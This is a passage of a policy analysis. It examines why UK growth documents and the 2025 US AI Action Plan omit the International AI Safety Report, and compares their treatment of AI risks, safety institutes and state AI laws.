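DSIT had room to include them in the sector plan, which has more than 120 endnotes. Most of the notes support economic claims. Officials cited the media company Tortoise for Britain's fourth place in a world ranking of AI, and a departmental study for its figure of 64,500 people employed in the British AI industry in 2023. They relied on the consultancy PwC for an estimate that emerging technologies could make the economy up to 8.4% larger by 2035. PwC had asked businesses about their investment plans and put the answers into an economic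 model. DSIT acknowledged in a note that the results were uncertain.

In his foreword, Kyle wrote that "now is no time for caution". He was referring to investment in new technologies generally, including quantum scanners and engineered biology, not to AI safety tests. He had warned of a possible catastrophe four months earlier, but the AI chapter did not include that warning.

The sector plan presents safety mostly as a business opportunity. DSIT wanted to develop the market for AI assurance, in which firms check whether AI systems work as their makers claim, and hoped it would be worth £6.5 billion a year to the economy by 2035. The 2025 Report's findings about unreliable tests would have been relevant, because an assurance firm can sell a certificate even if its methods aren't good enough to justify one.

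The department also promised to carry out Clifford's recommendations on regulation "in full". The measures it described were helping regulators improve their AI skills and asking them to report on how they promote innovation. Its timeline includes a cyber security bill for 2025 but no bill on frontier AI.

A month later, the UK government gave the AI Security Institute a more prominent place in its *UK Compute Roadmap*, promising dedicated computing power to both the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. This promise was arguably more useful to safety research than a citation would have been, since the institute cannot study large models without computing power. The roadmap's evidence annex described AI's rapid progress and reported that 21% of British businesses were using the technology in July 2025, up from 13% a year before.

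### One year on

The UK government published *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) on 29 January 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 Report and after both Key Updates had come out. In it, the government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of Clifford's 50 recommendations. The document does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

Unlike the sector plan, the progress report discusses safety at some length. The AI Security Institute had received £240 million in the 2025 spending review and employed more than 100 researchers. As evidence of its success, officials listed the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, ten papers at a leading AI conference, a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science* and an international research programme on alignment. They did not list the International AI Safety Report, although Britain had commissioned it and the institute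 had helped to produce it.

The absence of the International AI Safety Report suggests that the government now preferred evidence that belonged entirely to its own institute. The report also belongs to Bengio and its other contributors, so it is harder to present as a British achievement. But officials may have left it out only because Clifford made no recommendation about it.

The government took a similar approach to jobs. Although the 2025 Report already covered effects on the labour market among its systemic risks, Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, announced a new domestic body, the Future of Work Unit, to provide "authoritative evidence" on the subject.

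The progress report also does not mention the frontier AI law that DSIT had promised a year earlier. Recommendation 23 covered both the institute and regulation, but officials described only the half about the institute.

### Why the growth documents leave the report out

| Document | Date | Names the report? | Main evidence or authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan | 13 January 2025 | No | Skills data, business interviews, a consultancy's forecast |
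| Government response | 13 January 2025 | No | Clifford's recommendations |
| Kyle's Munich speech | 14 February 2025 | Yes | The institute's tests; the 2025 Report |
| Press release on the new name | 14 February 2025 | No | Statements from Kyle and others |
| Kyle's letter to a committee chair | 24 February 2025 | Yes | Growing AI capabilities; the 2025 Report |
| Digital and Technologies Sector Plan | 23 June 2025 | No | Market data and economic models |
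| Progress report | 29 January 2026 | No | The institute's research; progress on each commitment |

The two January 2025 documents do not cite the final Report because they were published before it. Timing does not explain why they also do not cite the Interim Report, or why the sector plan and the progress report cite no edition.

Genre explains more. The UK government's page for the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) calls Clifford's work a "roadmap" for capturing the benefits of AI. People read a roadmap to find out what the government will do, who is responsible and when. The trade body techUK judged the sector plan in this way a year later in *The Industrial Strategy* (2026), finding early implementation broadly encouraging except for help with electricity for digital infrastructure. A review of evidence that makes no recommendations is of little use for setting deadlines. But genre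 does not excuse Clifford's unsourced claim about expert opinion, because he cited sources for much less important points.

*Assigning risk to a specialist body* fits the progress report best. The government's AI Security Institute describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Officials who wanted to show that they took those risks seriously could point to the institute, as ministers did in Parliament. This explanation fits the sector plan less well, because DSIT did not mention the institute there either. The division of labour seems to have gone so far that the plan's AI chapter left out risk. The department's Director of AI Opportunities was responsible for all five of the plan's actions on AI, none of which was about frontier safety.

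By June 2026 the separation was formal, with the institute in the Cabinet Office and the growth agenda still in DSIT. The move may reduce the conflict of interest, but it also puts the scientists who study the risks further from the officials who decide which AI companies to support.

The kind of document explains where the report was cited better than a change of political priorities, which critics would probably suggest first. Hogan Lovells noticed a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth" as soon as the plan came out, but a general loss of interest in safety does not fit the £240 million for the institute. Kyle's politics also did not change between February and June, yet he cited the report in Munich and in his February letter to Onwurah, and wrote forewords to Clifford's plan and the sector plan, which do not cite it.

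Political priorities matter more in explaining the documents that the government never produced. It produced a sector plan, a compute roadmap and a progress report, all with budgets or deadlines, but not the promised consultation on frontier AI. A consultation paper would have had to describe the dangers of the most powerful models and justify new duties for the companies that make them. DSIT could hardly have written one without citing the International AI Safety Report, which Britain had commissioned to review those dangers.

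## The United States' AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, almost six months after the 2025 Report. The British plan had come out 16 days before the Report, but the American plan came out late enough to cite it. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains none of the Report's titles in its text or notes, and does not mention Bengio.

Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They described a race for "global dominance" in AI and recommended ways to win it, including less regulation, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. They also wanted the government to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and some of what they wrote about this resembles the Report.

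### The months before the plan

President Trump ordered the plan in Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, six days before the 2025 Report was published, so the order could not have cited the Report. Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the plan later described as one of the previous administration's "dangerous actions".

Bengio and his colleagues timed the Report for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In a joint foreword, the British and French ministers responsible for AI wrote that it laid the foundation for discussions there, and that nobody would adopt AI without safety because "safety brings trust". On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead (Shivaram, 2025).

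Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists Vance's four priorities. Vance wanted American AI to be the world's gold standard, governments to avoid excessive regulation, developers to remove ideological bias, and workers to benefit from growth. The United States did not join the statement that other countries signed in Paris.

The administration was more cautious about its own use of AI. In April the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told them to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy" and to favour AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" (quoted in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, 2026). This guidance covered the AI that agencies buy and use. The administration left the Report's main subject, what the most advanced models might do, whoever uses them, for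 the Action Plan.

### Thirty footnotes and one scientific study

All 30 of the plan's footnotes cite American federal documents. Twenty-four cite statutes, executive orders or a presidential memorandum. The other six cite Vance's speech, two memoranda on federal use of AI, a risk framework from the standards agency NIST, an Energy Department article about permits, and a NIST study of deepfake detection tools, which is the only scientific research in the notes. NIST published the study on 27 January 2025, two days before the Report came out.

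The Action Plan has no footnotes in its passages on evaluations, interpretability, biosecurity and national security risks, the subjects on which the Report would have been most useful. It therefore does not cite another review of the evidence in place of the Report on these subjects.

### Where the plan resembles the report

The AI Action Plan says that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It names cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for these risks with the companies that make them.

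The Report also treats AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as emerging risks. But the Action Plan's list of weapons is longer than the Report's, so it probably came from another source, as the EU's did. The White House also gave a reason for testing that has more to do with rivalry than with safety. It said American models are the most advanced, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

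On biosecurity, the plan proposes a stricter measure than testing. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order synthetic DNA, and a supplier can check both the order and the customer. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that make these checks, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The requirement applies to laboratories and their suppliers, not to AI developers. The checks would work whether or not AI had helped to design the virus, which is an advantage when experts disagree about how much AI helps.

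The strictest safety measure in Trump's plan extends a policy from Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked. The policy tied federal research money to DNA screening.

The AI Action Plan predicted that AI would help both attackers and defenders in cyberspace. It proposed a centre where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could share information about threats involving AI, and it called for federal cyber incident response teams to prepare for failures of AI systems. The plan said that infrastructure operators who adopt AI tools "can stay ahead of emerging threats". But three months later, the First Key Update said it was unclear whether attackers or defenders were benefiting more.

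The Action Plan most closely resembles the Report in its passage on interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. The Action Plan says that experts understand how language models work in general but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes the models hard to predict. The Report and Australia's guidance for businesses contain the same warning. The Action Plan's main concern is that the armed forces can't safely rely on a system they can't predict. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, "AI control" and resistance to attacks, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

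The AI Action Plan presents evaluations more favorably than the Report, which found that developers' spot checks often miss hazards. The plan calls rigorous evaluations a potentially "critical tool" and suggests that regulators might eventually use them to apply existing law. It also proposes research on how to measure AI systems, as well as secure sites for testing them in realistic settings. These proposals imply that existing tests are inadequate, but the plan does not describe how unreliable they are.

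These similarities do not show that the plan drew on the Report. The US AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models in August 2024, five months before the Report came out, so the government already thought that models might be dangerous enough to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thought that many of the plan's provisions belonged to an emerging bipartisan consensus. If ARI was right, these ideas could have come from almost anyone working on AI policy in Washington.

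### Risks that the plan omits or reverses

The table compares the plan with the 13 risks in the 2025 Report.

| Risk in the 2025 Report | Treatment in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Harm to individuals through fake content | Covered: sexual deepfakes and fake evidence in court |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Foreign influence and censorship only |
| Cyber offence | Covered |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Covered, with other weapons added |
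| Unreliable answers | Covered, mainly for defence and other high-stakes uses |
| Bias | Ideological bias only |
| Loss of control | Not named, though the plan supports research on "AI control" |
| Labour market | Covered: studies of job losses, and retraining |
| Global divide in AI research | Not treated as a risk; American dominance is the goal |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Partly: computing power for start-ups, preparation for failures in critical services |
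| Environment | Not treated as a risk; data centres would face looser environmental rules |
| Privacy | Mentioned mainly for federal data |
| Copyright infringement | Absent |

The AI Action Plan sought to move federal policy in the opposite direction on some of these subjects. It asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. It also promised to "reject radical climate dogma" and treated AI's energy needs as a reason to build more power stations.

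The AI Action Plan is closer to the Report on jobs, though it is not entirely consistent. Its introduction says that AI will improve workers' lives by complementing their work and "not replacing it". Later, it tells the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs because of AI, and to set up a research hub that would plan for a range of possible effects. The second approach fits the evidence better, since the Report describes the size of the effects as uncertain.

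The AI Action Plan did not list loss of control, in which a system escapes human oversight, among the dangers of AI. It promised only to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". DARPA's programme could still study loss of control, the Report's most disputed risk, because it includes research on "AI control", the term for methods of keeping an AI system safe even if it works against its users.

Another large gap concerns downloadable models. The Report has a separate section on how they affect the risks of AI. The plan promotes them because start-ups can adapt them, companies can use them without sending sensitive data to a supplier, and researchers need them for rigorous experiments. These are good reasons, but the plan leaves the decision about release to the developer and does not discuss what should happen if a model turns out to be useful for making weapons after it has been released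 and can no longer be recalled.

### What the public asked for

The White House asked for public comments before writing the plan. The deadline was 15 March, which gave people six weeks to read the 2025 Report. The federal research office NITRD lists 10,068 responses. Submitters had to let the government reuse their work "without attribution", according to *Request for Information for a new US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)*, an online guide to the process. Some responses may well have cited the Report, but because the plan credits none of them, its text doesn't show whether any proposal came from one that did.

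The overlap might have come from the prominent submissions. ARI (2025) wanted the AI Safety Institute to assess biological and cyber risks regularly and to test foreign models, citing British studies on both risks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, recommended that NIST work on the science of evaluations and on managing national security risks. The plan includes all of these tasks.

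The clearest match is a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for a study of ways to verify the location of AI chips, so that officials could detect smuggling to China. One method uses the time a chip takes to answer a signal to calculate how far away it could be at most. In July the White House told agencies to "explore" location verification. An IAPS researcher then pointed out that the think tank had championed the idea and published the first full report on it. IAPS had also suggested restructuring or replacing the AI Safety Institute, as long as some federal centre kept its functions. The government renamed the institute three months after the response and kept it in the Commerce Department.

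Jobs also came up in the comments. According to Just Security, Anthropic recommended that the White House monitor how AI changes the economy. Just Security also surveyed major submissions and found concern about China in nearly all of them.

The plan left out some other proposals. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centred AI, asked for wider access to open models and public computing power for researchers, and the plan includes both. The institute also asked for transparency requirements, reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. California's expert group, co-led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, recommended the same three measures in its draft report three days later, and the first two reached the state's SB 53 in some form. The federal plan made none of the three a duty on AI developers. Stanford HAI argued for these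 measures using Stanford's Transparency Index and other American work, without citing the 2025 Report.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) proposed compulsory outside checks on AI companies, which the White House did not adopt. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) went much further. It called for an outright ban on superintelligence and an independent regulator that would license the training of any model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The plan contains neither proposal. ControlAI's response did not mention the Report either. Its forecast that AI might match people at every intellectual task within two to four years relied on technical assessments, conversations with experts and public statements by AI companies' leaders.

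The White House accepted proposals for the government to learn more about AI and rejected those that would impose requirements on AI developers. This is one response to the evidence dilemma, although the drafters did not use the term. They thought AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", so they would hold back on rules and fund the collection of evidence. The weakness of this approach is that AI companies hold much of the evidence, and the plan gives CAISI no power to test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement.

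### The renamed institute

The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Britain had renamed its own institute four months earlier, replacing "safety" with "security". The plan gives CAISI security work similar to the old institute's, and some new political work, which is to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

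Outside the plan, CAISI still convenes the international network of safety institutes, according to Brookings. In 2026 it also began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The 2025 Report had discussed the benefits and risks of agents, but companies were selling them widely by the time the initiative began, so CAISI did not need the Report to notice them.

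If any American officials used the Report, they were probably at CAISI. Its staff have regular contact through the network with the British institute that helps to produce the Report, and the American member of the Report's advisory panel, Saif Khan, came from the department that houses CAISI. These links make it likely that CAISI staff knew the Report, but they don't show that staff used it in a test or a standard.

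### Why the plan does not cite the report

The Action Plan cites sparingly, which is enough to explain why it does not name the Report. It assigns work to federal agencies, and most of its footnotes identify a law or order relevant to that work. The Plan cites no American study to support its concerns about weapons and cyberattacks, though the drafters could easily have done so if they had wanted a scientific basis and objected only to the Report. Most policy documents do not refer to research, and the Plan does not do so on AI risk.

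Politics is a better explanation than the footnotes for why the plan omits some risks. Vance had announced a shift away from AI safety in February, and the plan does not use the phrase "AI safety". The drafters openly opposed federal attention to misinformation, diversity and climate change. They mostly kept risks they could present as threats from criminals and foreign enemies, or as problems for American workers. Rejection of the earlier safety agenda therefore explains the plan's choice of risks quite well, but the rejection was selective, since the administration still asked its scientists to test whether models could help with biological weapons.

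Distrust of international bodies may also have played a part. The White House complained that too many international efforts on AI had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. It named the UN and the OECD. Both had nominated members of the Report's panel, as China had, and the Chinese company Zhipu was among the firms that reviewed the Report.

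The plan's complaint about international processes fits the Report badly, since the Report recommends no regulations and contains no code of conduct. Companies gave feedback on the Report, but its independent experts had full discretion over the content. The White House was specifically worried about Chinese companies shaping standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It did not reject all work with other countries, since it wanted allies to adopt its export controls and DNA screening. No official gave distrust of international processes as a reason for leaving out the Report, and the plan's wording does not make clear whether it was one.

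The drafters clearly preferred domestic documents, but the plan's notes contain no intelligence assessments or studies from security think tanks. The drafters preferred federal authority to any outside evidence. For future evidence, they looked to CAISI, much as British ministers looked to their own institute when MPs asked about AI risk.

### The order against state AI laws

In July the White House wanted federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI-related money, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Congress had repeatedly failed to stop states from regulating AI, and its attempts had drawn criticism from both parties and from some governors, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The White House then turned to an executive order aimed at preempting state AI regulation.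 A draft leaked on 20 November, and Trump signed the final version on 11 December, eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not name the Report or either Key Update, although both updates were out by then. Trump justified the order by arguing that fifty sets of rules would be hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups, that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some were regulating business beyond their own borders. His example of forced bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

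He did not discuss whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, which was the main reason for the laws in California and New York. Someone could accept all three of his arguments and still think the country needed a federal law on catastrophic risk.

The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order did not itself cancel any state law. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, while leaving states free to protect children and to decide how their own governments use AI. The named exceptions do not include laws on catastrophic risk.

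The White House particularly targeted disclosure laws, telling the Commerce Department to identify any that might force AI companies to reveal information in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. California's experts, who favoured disclosure rules, had discussed the same constitutional problem. But the White House also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Under a strong standard, the commission could collect more evidence than California does, and from companies in every state, but a weak one could override SB 53 and leave the public with less information.

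### The American position on the 2026 edition

The United States declined to back the second full edition of the report, published on 3 February 2026. Bengio confirmed this and said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked why. Twenty-nine nations nominated panel members for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compared with 30 the year before.

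Officials did explain their general attitude later that month, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where Bengio presented the new edition. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, did not mention the report, but said that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He complained that too many international forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and warned that fear could hold back AI as it had held back nuclear power. In his view, policies focused on safety and "speculative risks" protect large companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

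Kratsios's point about competition is partly right, because a large company can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than a small one can. It applies less to laws like SB 53, which reserve their strictest duties for large developers. He also didn't say which risks he considered speculative. His own Action Plan had treated AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons as serious risks, and both are among the report's main emerging risks. He agreed with part of the foreword to the 2025 Report when he named a lack of public trust as one of two main obstacles to American adoption of AI. He wanted to build that trust by protecting children, workers and intellectual property, and preventing censorship.

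Opposition to global governance cannot fully explain the decision on the report, which binds no government and recommends no policy. The United States signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, which is also voluntary, and Brookings saw this as a possible sign of openness to non-binding cooperation. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, while the report is about its dangers. The administration may have objected to the report's subject, to particular findings, or to adding its name to another international project. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

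The decision is poor evidence about the Action Plan, which came out more than six months earlier. American officials were probably still commenting on drafts of the new edition after the White House published the plan, so the plan's omission of the 2025 Report did not mean that the government had stopped taking part. The United States joined the first edition's panel under Biden, and by February 2026 neither his administration nor Trump's had publicly disputed any of the report's findings.
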